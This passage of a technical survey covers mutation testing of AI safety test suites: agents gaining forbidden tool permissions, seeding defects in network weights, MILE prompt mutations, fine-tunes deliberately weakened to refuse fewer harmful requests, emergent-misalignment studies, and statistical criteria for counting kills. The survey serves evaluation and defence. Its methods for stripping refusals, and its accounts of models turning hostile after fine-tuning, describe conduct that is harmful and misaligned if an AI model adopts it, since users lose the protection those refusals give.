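| Random | 0.488 | 0.506 | 0.401 | 0.190 |
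| Full | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mutants in the denominator | 983 | 1,010 | 177 | 100 |

The developer suite did best of the three smaller suites, but it missed more than a quarter of the mutants under K-Struct and 44 percent under K-Safety. Under K-Outcome it killed every mutant that had lost a permission to use a tool, because it exercises the permitted tools directly, but only 38 percent of those with cleared instructions. The task suite killed 26 percent of the mutants with broken tools and the random suite 11 percent, because many of their conversations never reached the affected tool.

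### Why a test has to ask for the forbidden action

An ordinary test of a service fails when the agent loses a tool it needs, but it can still pass when the agent gains an extra one, because the agent can do everything it did before. Suppose the FAQ agent gains permission to call `update_seat`. Customers who ask about baggage still get the usual answer, and those who ask for a new seat still go to the seat-booking agent. The defect shows only when the FAQ agent has a reason to change a seat itself. A test could provide one by asking about baggage and then adding "and while you're there, move me to 14C". The original FAQ agent should refuse or hand the customer back, but the mutant may change the seat. In the published code, the instruction to ask for a confirmation number belongs to the seat-booking agent, so the mutant might not ask for one.

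*Testing Security Policies* (2007) described the same gap in access control, where tests of a program's functions exercise many of its security mechanisms without being designed to test them. Pretschner, Mouelhi and Le Traon, in *Model-Based Tests for Access Control Policies*, give the example of a library whose policy forbids borrowing books on holidays. One of their mutation operators replaces a prohibition with a permission. If it is applied to this rule, tests that borrow books on working days will still pass, and only a test that tries to borrow one on a holiday can expose the mutant. Functional tests can still be a useful starting point, and *Transforming and selecting functional test cases for security policy testing* describes a method that uses mutated policies to adapt them into security tests.

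The task suite contains no probes, yet it caught half of the K-Safety mutants, probably in part because many of the restrictions only divide up the work. Two of the four restrictions in the airline workflow bar an agent from looking up answers to common questions. If the triage agent gains that tool, it may answer the baggage question itself, so an ordinary message can produce a "forbidden" call. Ordinary tests would probably do worse on forbidden actions that few honest customers request, such as refunding a ticket to someone else's card. Kahani and Bagherzadeh note that if a model never took a forbidden action without being asked, the three smaller suites would score zero on K-Safety.

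A probe also has to reach the right agent. In the earlier paper, Kahani and Bagherzadeh sent probes to the unaltered workflows, rewording each up to five times, and triggered the targeted forbidden call for 23 of the 248 restrictions. They triggered none for the airline workflow's four restrictions, mostly because the requests went to the agent that owned the tool. This routing is good in the original workflow, but in a mutant it would hide the loosened permission. To check the FAQ agent, a tester may have to start the conversation with that agent or open with a question that keeps the customer there.

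### What the removed restrictions measure

The three smaller suites caught between 19 and 28 percent of the `RES-REM` mutants, the lowest rate for any mutation operator. These figures do not mean that suites miss about three-quarters of the cases in which an agent gains a forbidden power, and the study's account of these mutants is inconsistent.

In their introduction, Kahani and Bagherzadeh write that removing the FAQ agent's restriction "silently grants a forbidden booking action", and in the results they attribute the low rate to this added capability. Elsewhere they state that removing a restriction adds no permission, "so the tool stays uncallable". The correct account depends on how the software handles a call that no rule covers. The library policy of Pretschner and colleagues has an explicit default for such cases, either permission or prohibition. Deleting a prohibition opens access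 if the default is permission, and otherwise has no effect on what the agent can do.

The results support the second reading. K-Safety could kill 116 of the 126 `RES-RELAX` mutants but none of the 126 `RES-REM` mutants. Removing a restriction never led to a completed forbidden call, even though the full suite had a probe for every restriction.

Yet 100 of the 126 counted as detectable under K-Outcome and 91 under K-Struct, so something in the runs differed. The log is the most obvious candidate. When an agent attempts a forbidden call, the original workflow records a blocked call, and the mutant, which no longer has the restriction, presumably does not. But this requires the agent to attempt the call, and in the earlier experiment the probes achieved that for only 9 percent of restrictions. Differences between the two set-ups may explain the gap. Chance variation between runs is another possible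 explanation, but although the authors write that they report how often the unaltered workflow would "kill" itself under the same rule, they give no figure.

The 19 to 28 percent therefore measures how often the smaller suites detected a difference in steps or verdict after losing a prohibition that was redundant in this software. The `RES-RELAX` mutants are better evidence about loosened permissions, since their agents could make the forbidden call. The smaller suites caught 49 to 62 percent of those mutants under K-Outcome. Under K-Safety, which pools them with the swapped tools, the range is 40 to 56 percent. Missing roughly half of loosened permissions is still a poor result, but it is better than the miss rate of about three-quarters implied by the 19 to 28 percent.

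`RES-REM` may not represent a mistake that developers of these workflows could make. In all ten workflows, the total number of allowed and restricted edges equals the number of agents multiplied by the number of tools. This suggests that the extraction software marks every pair without a permission as restricted, and that the developers never wrote the prohibitions down. In the airline code, the seat-booking agent has a list of tools that includes `update_seat`. The realistic mistake is adding that tool to another agent's list, which is `RES-RELAX`.

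### The perfect score and the size of the suites

The full suite scores 1.000 by construction, because the denominator contains only mutants that at least one obligation exposes, and the full suite contains every obligation. The authors acknowledge this and treat the suite as a reference point. Under K-Struct, restricting the denominator this way excludes 101 of the 1,084 mutants. If all of them were real defects that the messages failed to bring out, the full suite would score 91 percent and the developer suite 65 percent. Some may be equivalent mutants, in which case the true figures are higher. Distinguishing the two would require tests from outside the study's own set of obligations.

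The suites also differ in size, with 403 messages in the full suite, at most 98 in the task suite and about 40 in the random suite. The random suite caught almost half of the K-Struct mutants with a tenth of the full suite's messages. Kahani and Bagherzadeh attribute the differences in mutants caught to which obligations each suite selects, but a larger suite would be expected to catch more anyway. Pretschner and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing their access-control tests with the same number of random ones. Some of the strategies that used the policy killed considerably more mutants than random tests did, and tests that ignored the policy did about as well as random ones.

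The random suite also has probes, although the authors claim that only the full suite does. Restrictions account for 248 of the 403 obligations, so a uniform 10 percent sample should contain about 25 probes. The random suite still had the lowest K-Safety score, perhaps because a probe for one agent and tool usually does little to test another pair. This fits the argument that a test has to request the particular action that the defect permits.

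All the agents ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. A stronger model might keep to its assigned tools more reliably, and ordinary tests would then expose fewer loosened permissions. Its behavior might also vary less between runs, which would reduce accidental kills. The authors expect the absolute scores to change with the model and leave open whether the ranking of the suites would hold. Running every message three more times on the unaltered workflows would show how many kills are accidental. This would take 1,209 runs, about 4 percent of the number the study has already used.

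## Seeding defects in model weights

To check whether a test suite would detect a weakening of the refusals a model learned in training, the tester needs a copy of the model with altered weights. Most methods for making such copies come from work on much smaller neural networks, such as ones that recognise handwritten digits.

### DeepMutation: defects before and after training

A neural network passes its input through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the signals it receives by weights and adds up the results, and training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of labelled examples. A developer's mistake can therefore be in the training data or in the training program. *DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) defines eight source-level mutation operators, five for the data and three for the program. The data operators duplicate, mislabel or remove examples,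 shuffle their order, or add noise. The program operators make changes such as removing a layer. The tester then retrains the network, and the retrained network is the mutant.

Eight model-level mutation operators change the trained network directly, without retraining it. One replaces a weight with a random value, usually close to the original. Others shuffle a neuron's incoming weights, cut a neuron off from the next layer, or swap two neurons.

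Ma and colleagues tried both kinds on three networks with between about 108,000 and 1.1 million weights. Two networks read handwritten digits from a collection called MNIST, and the third sorted the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes such as airplanes and cats. Most of the mutation operators changed 1 percent of the data, weights or neurons. With a large test set, almost any mutant gets at least one image wrong, so a rule that counts one wrong answer as a kill would give nearly every test set a high score. The researchers counted classes instead:

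mutation score = classes killed, summed over all mutants ÷ (number of mutants × number of classes)

A test set kills a class of a mutant if the mutant misclassifies at least one image from that class that the baseline got right. Ma and colleagues discarded any mutant that got more than 20 percent of the images wrong.

Nobody has an independent ranking of test sets to compare such scores with, so the researchers made a good and a bad test set for each comparison. The good one drew evenly on all ten classes, while the bad one took about 80 percent of its images from a single class. The even sample scored higher every time, but this is partly because the score counts classes, which favours a sample with plenty of images from each. The average error rate on the mutants doesn't have that bias, and it was also higher for the even sample in every setting, though sometimes only slightly (4.55 against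 4.30 percent in one case).

A larger test set did not always produce a higher error rate. On CIFAR-10, an even sample of 1,000 test images produced an average error rate of 17.2 percent on the source-level mutants, while 5,000 training images produced 3.8 percent. The network had probably fitted its training images so closely that small changes rarely caused errors on them.

Counting classes would also suit a safety suite, with types of harm in place of types of image. A suite with 500 requests about weapons and five about self-harm might detect every model whose refusals had weakened in general, yet barely test refusals of self-harm requests. A score that counts harm categories would reveal this gap, which a single pass rate could hide.

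### DeepCrime: mutation operators from reported faults

*DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) set out to design mutation operators that imitate human mistakes, which Ma and colleagues had not intended theirs to do. *DeepCrime* draws on three earlier studies of faults in deep learning projects, which used forum posts, GitHub issues and interviews. It leaves out faults that crash the program, since any test would catch those, and arrives at 35 operators. The DeepCrime tool implements 24 of them.

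Some of DeepCrime's 24 mutation operators resemble the earlier data changes, such as wrong labels or too few examples of a rare class. Others imitate poor choices in the training program. The developer may set the learning rate too low, so that each adjustment to the weights is too small, or stop training after too few passes through the data. The loss function, the formula that training is meant to minimise, may be wrong for the task. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) reports that the 24 operators are based on 793 real faults. It also notes that DeepCrime introduces one change at a time, whereas a real faulty program may contain several faults.

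Many of these mutation operators have adjustable strength. Deleting 1 percent of the training data may have no visible effect, while deleting 99 percent ruins the network. DeepCrime tests the strongest setting and then repeatedly halves the range, looking for a mutant just strong enough to be killed.

The drawback is the amount of training required. Two training runs of the same program produce slightly different networks, so DeepCrime by default trains the baseline and each mutant 20 times and compares the two groups statistically. *TensorMutation* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2026) cites a comparison on one small digit-reading network in which DeepCrime took more than 123 hours. DeepMutation++, a successor to DeepMutation that changes only trained networks, took less than 49 minutes. Most companies can't train a large language model from scratch even once, so nobody is likely to do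 it 20 times for each mutant.

### MuFF and the attempt to improve cheap mutants

Changing a trained network is fast, but the changes, such as reversing the sign of a neuron's output, don't correspond to any known developer mistake. A study by Ahmed and colleagues found that mutants from DeepCrime, which seeds faults before training, behaved more like real faults than those from DeepMutation++, which alters the trained network.

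The mutants that take little compute to make are also erratic. *MUFF* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) applied the same sign-reversing mutation operator twice to one digit-reading network, and the two mutants' accuracies differed by 44 percentage points. Other mutants behave just like the original network. The operator that removes a layer can often remove only dropout layers, which are active only during training, so the result is an equivalent mutant.

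MuFF's solution is a gentler change. Its "weight inhibitor" picks a random 5 percent of the weights and shrinks each one:

new weight = old weight × (1 − λ)

One of MuFF's mutation operators shrinks weights by an amount set by λ, which lies between 0 (no change) and 1 (the connection is cut), so a weight never grows or changes sign. A second operator, the "neuron inhibitor", shrinks the outgoing weights of randomly chosen neurons. MuFF applies each change to 20 separately trained copies of the baseline and discards a mutant if its average performance is still too uncertain after up to 100 trials. Like DeepCrime, it repeatedly halves the search range to find a mutant that is barely killable.

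Kim and colleagues compared the three tools by sensitivity, which measures how far the mutation score falls when a weak test set replaces a strong one. A sensitivity of 100 percent means the strong set killed mutants and the weak set killed none. For the two classification tasks, the weak set kept only the inputs the baseline classified with high confidence.

| | MuFF | DeepCrime | DeepMutation++ |
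|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 85% | 20% |
| Recognising speakers | 92% | 47% | 7% |
| Estimating gaze direction | 29% | 26% | 1% |
| Steering a simulated car | 89% | 50% | 40% |
| Average time to make one mutant | 339 seconds | 20,545 seconds | 23 seconds |

MuFF's average sensitivity is 60 points above DeepMutation++'s and 25 points above DeepCrime's, and it made mutants 61 times faster than DeepCrime. Kim and colleagues helped DeepMutation++ by giving it the same search for barely killable mutants that MuFF uses. But the comparison may overstate MuFF's sensitivity, because the researchers assumed perfect sensitivity whenever the search with the weak test set found no usable mutant. In preliminary trials on the gaze and steering tasks, this happened because none of the candidates was stable, which doesn't show that the weak tests are weak.

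A highly sensitive mutant can distinguish a good test set from a poor one without resembling any fault that occurs in practice. When Kim and colleagues compared activity patterns inside the networks, MuFF's mutants resembled one another and differed clearly from DeepCrime's.

TensorMutation aims to produce realistic defects without retraining a model for each one. Ahmed and colleagues collected 25,252 pairs, each with a small classifier and a version of it that DeepCrime had damaged. They set aside nine of the 71 classifiers for testing and used pairs from the rest to train a separate network to predict how each weight would change if someone retrained a classifier with a particular fault. On the nine test classifiers, the direction of the predicted changes agreed weakly with that of the real ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.23, where 1 would be perfect. The overall error was about the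 same as that from predicting no change.

The predicted mutants failed on some of the same inputs as the retrained ones. The median overlap was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 for random changes of the same size, but the predicted mutants did better than the random changes on only five of the nine classifiers. This evidence is too weak to show that predicted mutants can replace retrained ones, and all nine classifiers were of one simple type.

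Testing many mutants can take a lot of compute even when each one takes little. In *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering*, Lyons and Ghanbari (2025) made three mutants for every neuron. Grouping similar mutants and testing one from each group made the analysis 35 percent faster, with an average error of 2 percent in the mutation score. Grouping similar neurons and altering each group at once saved about twice as much time, but the average error rose to 27 percent. Testing a language model one neuron at a time is unrealistic because language models have billions of weights, while the networks in this study had fewer than half a million.

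### MILE: defects in worked examples

A language model can pick up a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. The weights stay the same, but the examples partly serve as training data, and a tester can damage them in similar ways. In *MILE*, Wei, Zhang and Sun (2024) did this with three open models of about seven billion weights each, on tasks that included judging whether a film review was positive and whether two sentences meant the same thing.

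Each prompt contained 20 solved examples, and each of six mutation operators produced 20 mutants of the prompt. The table gives the share of test questions that the model answered incorrectly with at least one of an operator's 20 mutants, counting only questions it had answered correctly with the original prompt.

| Change to the examples | Questions affected |
|---|---|
| Put them in a different order | 59% |
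| Give one a wrong label | 52% |
| Replace one label with a meaningless symbol | 36% |
| Repeat one example | 25% |
| Replace one with an example from a translation task | 23% |
| Cut off half of one example's text | 13% |

Wei and colleagues evaluated the method much as Ma and colleagues had, by comparing balanced test sets with unbalanced ones. The balanced sets killed 68 percent of the mutants on average and the unbalanced ones 44 percent. One wrong answer was enough to kill a mutant, so larger test sets scored higher, and slight variation in a model's answers to similar prompts would have produced many kills by itself.

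Reordering affected the most questions, but it introduces no mistake because every example is still correct. Killing such a mutant is therefore not evidence that a suite can catch errors.

The wrong label is the more relevant change for a deployer. The pharmacy's system prompt might include a sample conversation in which the assistant sends a parent to a pharmacist. If somebody edits the sample so that the assistant names a dose instead, it contradicts the written rule, which is unchanged. Only a request like the parent's is likely to expose the mutant.

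### Weakened fine-tunes

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Companies use it to teach a model their tone or products. It can also remove what the model learned in training, whereas damaged examples can mislead the model but leave that learning intact. A weakened fine-tune is a mutant that a tester makes by fine-tuning a model to refuse fewer harmful requests or follow its safety rules less reliably.

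For language models, a tester can seed a defect in the training data and repeat only a short final stage of training. This is a compromise between DeepCrime's approach and MuFF's, and many real defects also come from training data. Adding random noise to the weights would take even less computation, but noise strong enough to affect refusals would probably also damage the model's grammar and knowledge, which almost any test would detect.

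Weakened fine-tunes also correspond to a defect that developers can introduce by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a chat version of Llama 2 on ordinary collections of instructions and answers that were not chosen to be harmful. Both models complied with more harmful requests afterwards. The size of the effect in these 2023 models is weak evidence about current ones, but the mistake is still plausible. A pharmacy could fine-tune its assistant on old chat transcripts to make it friendlier and never check whether it still refuses what it should.

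Later work found that the damage can spread well beyond the subject of the training. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. Some of the resulting models gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to programming. This wider effect did not appear when the requests in the training examples gave a legitimate reason for the insecure code, such as a computer security class. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training on bad medical advice, and in much smaller models.

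A tester can make a weakened fine-tune by repeating the accident, which means fine-tuning on the deployer's own harmless data and measuring what the model has lost. This is realistic, but the tester can't choose the size of the loss, and there may be none. Alternatively, the tester can deliberately train the model towards less safe answers, which gives control over the size and subject of the defect but is less realistic. Testers can also train a model to misbehave only under particular conditions, but this tests whether a suite can detect a concealed fault, not the decline that a weakened fine-tune tests for.

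Either way, the tester needs the weights or a fine-tuning service. A pharmacy that rents a model over the internet may have neither. It could run its suite on a weakened version of an open model, but a suite that detects weakened refusals in one model might miss them in another whose refusals fail on different topics. A model with weakened refusals could do harm outside the test, so the public should not have access to it and it should have no working connection to customers' records. There is rarely a reason to keep it after the analysis.

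### Why a graded series is better than one broken model

A model that agrees to most harmful requests is not a useful mutant because it is too easy to detect. Real drops in refusal rate may be much smaller, and a suite that catches this model might still miss one that refuses slightly less often than the baseline.

A graded series is a set of mutants with the same defect at different strengths. One way to make it is to save copies of the model at intervals during a single fine-tuning run, so that the earliest copy has changed least. Another uses an adapter, a small set of added weights that fine-tuning adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. If *W* stands for the original weights and *D* for the change that the trained adapter makes to them, the tester can add only part of the change:

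*W*(α) = *W* + α*D*

Researchers can vary the strength of a seeded defect by saving copies of the model during fine-tuning or by scaling a trained adapter by a factor α, where α = 0 gives the baseline and α = 1 gives the full fine-tune. The advantage of saved copies is that a real training run could have produced each one by stopping at that point. Scaling needs only one trained adapter and allows any strength in between, but a half-strength adapter may behave in ways that no training run would produce.

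The strength setting α doesn't measure how unsafe a mutant is. A model with α = 0.5 need not be half as unsafe as one with α = 1, and Turner and colleagues found that broad misbehaviour can appear quite suddenly during training. The tester therefore has to measure each mutant's safety on a reference set, a large collection of requests written separately from the suite, and have people check the grades. The suite can't be used for this measurement because it is what the mutants are meant to evaluate.

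The figures below are invented to show how such a series works. Two suites have 50 harmful requests each, and an assistant passes a suite if it refuses at least 45.

| Adapter strength | Refusals on the reference set | Refusals on suite A (crude requests) | Refusals on suite B (varied requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 98% | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 0.25 | 95% | 50 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 50 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
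| 0.75 | 70% | 48 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| 1 | 35% | 20 of 50 | 15 of 50 |

Both suites kill the strongest mutant, so the tester needs the weaker mutants in the series to tell them apart. Suite B fails the assistant once its refusal rate on the reference set has dropped to 88 percent, but suite A still passes it at 70 percent, when it complies with almost a third of the harmful requests. If the pharmacy considers a drop to 90 percent unacceptable, suite A will not detect it, and suite B may or may not, because its detection limit is somewhere between 95 and 88 percent.

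More mutants between those two would locate the limit more exactly. Repeated halving, as in DeepCrime and MuFF, is an efficient way to choose their strengths, but Kim and colleagues state that it assumes stronger settings do more damage. With a language model, the tester should first check this assumption on the reference set, because halving can settle on the wrong point if refusals fall, recover and fall again as the strength increases.

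DeepCrime's mutation score is based on the same idea. In an example from Humbatova and colleagues, the mutation operator deletes up to 99 percent of the training data. The reference set, which is the training data, detects the damage once more than 5 percent is missing, and the test set detects it from 25 percent. The test set therefore covers 74 of the 94 percentage points over which the damage is detectable, or 79 percent. For a safety suite, the point at which detection begins is probably more useful than this percentage, which depends on how far the tester chose to extend the series. Adding several very unsafe models to the table above would raise both suites' scores without improving either suite.

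### Side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually also changes behavior that the tester didn't intend to change. If a suite detects only one of these unintended changes, it still kills the mutant and is wrongly counted as having detected a decline in safety.

The most obvious side effect is lost capability. A fine-tuned assistant may become worse at ordinary tasks, such as stating when the pharmacy opens, and a suite that includes such a task will then fail it. Lost capability can also conceal the defect. If the mutant agrees to a harmful request but produces nonsense, a grader that checks for usable harmful information will pass the answer. Running a set of ordinary tasks on the baseline and every mutant in the series shows how much fine-tuning has reduced capability.

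A change of style can mislead the grader. Suppose the baseline refuses with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", while the mutant, fine-tuned only on very short examples, just answers "No." A grader that looks for an apology will mark this refusal as compliance, so the mutant is killed even if it refuses as often as the baseline. An LLM judge is less likely to make that mistake, but IMDA warns that it may favour longer answers. The simplest check is for a person to read some of the answers that killed the mutant.

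Emergent misalignment is a problem when the tester wants a narrow defect. The pharmacy might fine-tune a mutant to give careless advice about children's medicines, to learn whether its test suite covers that topic. If the training also makes the assistant hostile in general conversation, a suite with no questions about children can still kill the mutant. The tester can detect this by checking which requests the mutant failed. If none concerned children's medicines, the kill is not evidence that the suite covers them.

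A control helps with all three problems. The tester fine-tunes a second copy of the baseline on the same number of examples, matched in length and style but with safe answers. Suppose the baseline refuses 49 of suite B's 50 requests, the control 44 and the mutant 42. The suite fails both the mutant and the control, and most of the drop would have happened even with safe answers. For a similar purpose, Betley and colleagues used examples with a legitimate reason for the insecure code, and Ahmed and colleagues used random changes matched in size to their predicted ones.

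The control may also be faulty. Qi and colleagues found that harmless examples can themselves weaken refusals, so the suite may be right to fail the control. The tester can check this with the reference set. If the control refuses about as often as the baseline there, the suite is reacting to something other than safety. If it refuses less often, the control is another weakened fine-tune, and the tester needs a different one. Adding ordinary conversations with the baseline's own answers to the fine-tuning examples may help, because they train the model to keep its usual behaviour on everything except the intended defect.

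## Deciding whether a test suite has caught a defect

The weakened fine-tune refused 42 of suite B's 50 requests and so failed by three. If this mutant refuses each request with 88 percent probability, it reaches the pass mark of 45 in about 44 percent of runs. The tester therefore can't tell from one run whether suite B catches it, and needs a kill criterion that allows for chance.

### Why a different answer is not enough

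For an ordinary program, a suite kills a mutant if any output differs from the original program's. A language model picks each word partly at random, so two runs of the unaltered assistant rarely produce the same paragraph. Bhardwaj lists other causes of variation, such as updates to the underlying model. If any difference counted as a kill, every suite would kill an exact copy of the unaltered assistant.

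Comparing grades instead of wording doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a suite has 300 prompts and the baseline fails each one 1 percent of the time. The tester runs the suite once on the baseline and once on an exact copy. The chance that the copy fails at least one prompt that the baseline passed is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.99)³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

Jahangirova and Tonella (2019) argued in *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems* that a kill needs a statistical definition for neural networks. A network's errors and accuracy vary from one training run to the next, so a newly wrong answer or a lower accuracy does not show that a mutation had any effect.

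In those experiments, the randomness comes from training. Editing a system prompt involves no training, so the randomness comes from generating answers, and the tester can run the same assistant many times. A weakened fine-tune has both kinds of randomness. Twenty answers per prompt from one fine-tuned copy show whether the suite catches that copy. To claim that the suite catches the effect of training on certain examples, the tester has to fine-tune several copies, because copies trained on the same examples may lose different numbers of refusals.

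Repeated runs are informative only if they are independent. Bhardwaj warns that some providers store answers and return them when a request is repeated, in which case 20 runs may provide no more information than one. A provider might also update the model during the analysis. Alternating between baseline and mutant runs keeps such an update from affecting only one set of runs.

### Four kill criteria

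| Criterion | The suite kills the mutant if |
|---|---|
| Any newly failed input | the baseline passes some prompt and the mutant fails it |
| Majority vote | the baseline passes some prompt in most of its runs and the mutant fails it in most |
| Mean score | the mutant's average score over repeated runs is significantly lower, by at least a minimum amount |
| Fisher's exact test per input | the mutant fails some prompt significantly more often than the baseline |

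The 95 percent above rules out the first criterion for anything but a suite whose results never vary.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh used a majority vote over three runs. If a system fails a prompt with probability *q* on each run, it fails the vote with probability 3*q*² − 2*q*³. For *q* = 1 percent this is 0.03 percent, and with 300 prompts the chance of falsely killing an exact copy drops from 95 percent to about 9 percent. Three runs are too few for prompts with less stable results. If the baseline fails a prompt 30 percent of the time, then in 17 percent of comparisons the baseline passes the vote and an exact copy fails it. The vote also hides real damage, because a mutant that gives a dangerous answer to a prompt one time in five fails the vote on that prompt only about 10 percent of the time.

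The mean-score criterion comes from Jahangirova and Tonella, and DeepCrime adopted it. The tester runs the whole suite *n* times on each system and compares the two lists of scores. The suite kills the mutant if

*p* < α and *d* ≥ β

Here *p* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the mutation had no effect. Cohen's *d* is the gap between the two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation, which measures how much they vary from run to run. *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* (Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol, 2023) gives DeepCrime's thresholds as α = 0.05 and β = 0.5.

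The second condition is meant to exclude differences too small to matter. Humbatova and colleagues set DeepCrime's default to 20 runs a side. With that many runs, the condition excludes nothing, because *d* has to reach about 0.6 before *p* falls below 0.05. It starts to exclude differences only above about 30 runs a side.

### How much the verdict depends on the sample

Tambon and colleagues measured how often DeepCrime's mean-score criterion gives the same result twice. They trained 200 copies of DeepCrime's digit-reading network normally, and 200 mutants for each of five amounts of deleted training data. They then drew 20 normal copies and 20 mutants at random, applied the criterion, and repeated this thousands of times. The first row of the table compares normal copies with other normal copies.

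| Training data deleted | Comparisons that counted as a kill |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 3.12% | 13% |
| 9.29% | 45% |
| 12.38% | 47% |
| 18.57% | 85% |
| 30.93% | 100% |

Two testers with the same network, defect and test set could therefore report opposite results. Inconsistent results had already appeared within a single analysis of the networks that DeepCrime's developers had published. The criterion killed the mutant with 9.29 percent of the data deleted but not the more damaged one, with 12.38 percent deleted.

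A test with α = 0.05 should raise about as many false alarms as the 6 percent in the first row, which Tambon and colleagues present as a fault. The middle rows are more troubling because they reflect low power, meaning a low chance of detecting a difference that exists. More runs would push each figure towards 0 or 100 percent.

They instead report the probability that the test set kills a mutant, which they estimate by repeated sampling. They then sort mutants into those the test set probably kills, those it probably doesn't, and those for which the evidence is too weak to decide. They based the cut-offs partly on their own three networks, so a tester working with language models would have to set new ones. Training 200 copies of a large model for each mutant is not feasible, but running an assistant 200 times with an edited prompt may be.

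The test in the first row is worth using with any criterion. The tester splits the baseline's runs into two batches and treats one as a mutant. Repeating the split shows how often the criterion "kills" a system with no defect.

### How adding tests can undo a kill

A kill criterion is monotonic if a suite that kills a mutant still kills it after someone adds more tests. The ordinary criterion for software is monotonic, since the test that exposed the mutant is still there, but the mean-score criterion is not.

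Kim and colleagues used the mean-score criterion in MuFF. *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) later applied it to 20 normal digit-reading networks and 20 instances of a mutant trained with a different batch size, which is the number of examples a network processes between weight updates. The test set grew from 100 to 10,000 images, 100 at a time. It killed the mutant at 800 images, but the mutant survived at 900.

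The invented figures below show how this could happen to the pharmacy. The first suite has 20 questions about medicines. The second adds 36 ambiguous requests that both the baseline and the mutant fail half the time. Each suite runs 20 times on each system.

| Suite | Baseline failures per run | Mutant failures per run | Standard deviation | *d* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine questions | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.003 |
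| With 36 ambiguous requests | 19 | 20 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

The mutant still fails one more question per run than the baseline, but the ambiguous requests add so much variation that the difference no longer stands out.

Kim and colleagues attribute the loss to added inputs that both networks get right or both get wrong, but this explanation is incomplete. If both systems pass a new prompt on every run, the gap between the average scores shrinks, but the standard deviation shrinks in proportion, so *d* and *p* stay the same. The kill is lost only when the new prompts add variation of their own, or when the tester has set the minimum difference in percentage points.

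It is also debatable whether losing the kill is an error. If the pharmacy looks only at the overall pass rate, the larger suite is worse at revealing this defect. If it looks at each prompt, the larger suite reveals the defect just as well, and the criterion should still count the kill.

### Fisher's exact test on each prompt

The replacement proposed by Kim and colleagues tests each input separately. In their example, they try one input on 20 normal networks and 20 mutants. For an assistant, the counts would come from running one prompt 20 times on the normal system and 20 times on the mutant.

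| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 17 | 3 |
| Mutant | 11 | 9 |

Fisher's exact test takes the totals as fixed, here 28 correct answers out of 40, and asks how likely such an uneven split would be if the two systems were equally reliable. The probability of this exact table is

C(20,17) × C(20,11) ÷ C(40,28) = 0.034

where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Kim and colleagues print this formula as the *p*-value, but a *p*-value must also include every table at least as extreme. With 18, 19 or 20 correct answers for the baseline and the total still 28, the probabilities are 0.0063, 0.0006 and 0.00002, which brings the sum to 0.041. The equally extreme tables in which the mutant does better double it to 0.082. This is the value the authors report, so their software evidently added the tails. A tester who used the printed formula would get 0.034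 and wrongly count a kill.

If the baseline gives one more correct answer, making it 18 correct against 11, the two-sided *p* falls to 0.031 and the input becomes a killing input.

A tester who decided beforehand to count only inputs on which the mutant does worse could use the one-sided value of 0.041, and 17 against 11 would be enough to count the defect as caught. This fits a safety suite, because its purpose is to detect mutants that get worse. But choosing the direction of the test after seeing the results roughly doubles the false alarms.

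Kim and colleagues define a mutant as killed if the test set contains at least one killing input, or at least τ of them for a stricter standard. Adding inputs can't remove a killing input, so the criterion is monotonic. Testers can also compare two test sets that kill the same mutants by counting the killing inputs in each. Kim and colleagues expect this count to be a sensitive measure but have not yet tested this.

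*UAMTERS* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar criterion to robots that recognise objects in camera images. Its mutants behave randomly, as language models do, because the mutation switches off some neurons at random each time the network runs. The method keeps only the images that the original handles correctly and runs each one repeatedly. The suite kills the mutant if, on at least one image, errors appear more often than chance would explain. A tester who applied this filter to an assistant would need to run the baseline many times on each prompt. A baseline that passes a prompt once may still fail it a third of the time, and an exact copy would soon appear to have a defect on that prompt.

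### What it costs to test every prompt

Running a separate test on each prompt gives chance many opportunities. Because Fisher's test works with small whole numbers, its real false-alarm rate is usually below the nominal 5 percent. For a prompt that both systems fail one time in five, with 20 runs a side, it is about 2 percent. If all 300 prompts in a suite had that rate, the chance of "killing" an exact copy of the baseline would be

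1 − 0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8 percent

This is close to the worst case. A prompt that the baseline never fails can't produce a false alarm on an exact copy of the baseline. If only 30 of the 300 prompts have unstable results, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 45 percent, which is still far too high.

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. For 300 prompts, *p* must fall below 0.05 ÷ 300, or about 0.00017. If the baseline passes a prompt in all 20 runs, the mutant must fail at least 5 of its own 20 runs for the prompt to count as a killing input without the correction, and at least 11 with it. A mutant that answers one in three requests for a six-year-old's ibuprofen dose would reach 11 failures only about 4 percent of the time. With 100 runs each for the baseline and the mutant, 13 failures are enough, but each mutant then has to generate 30,000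 answers.

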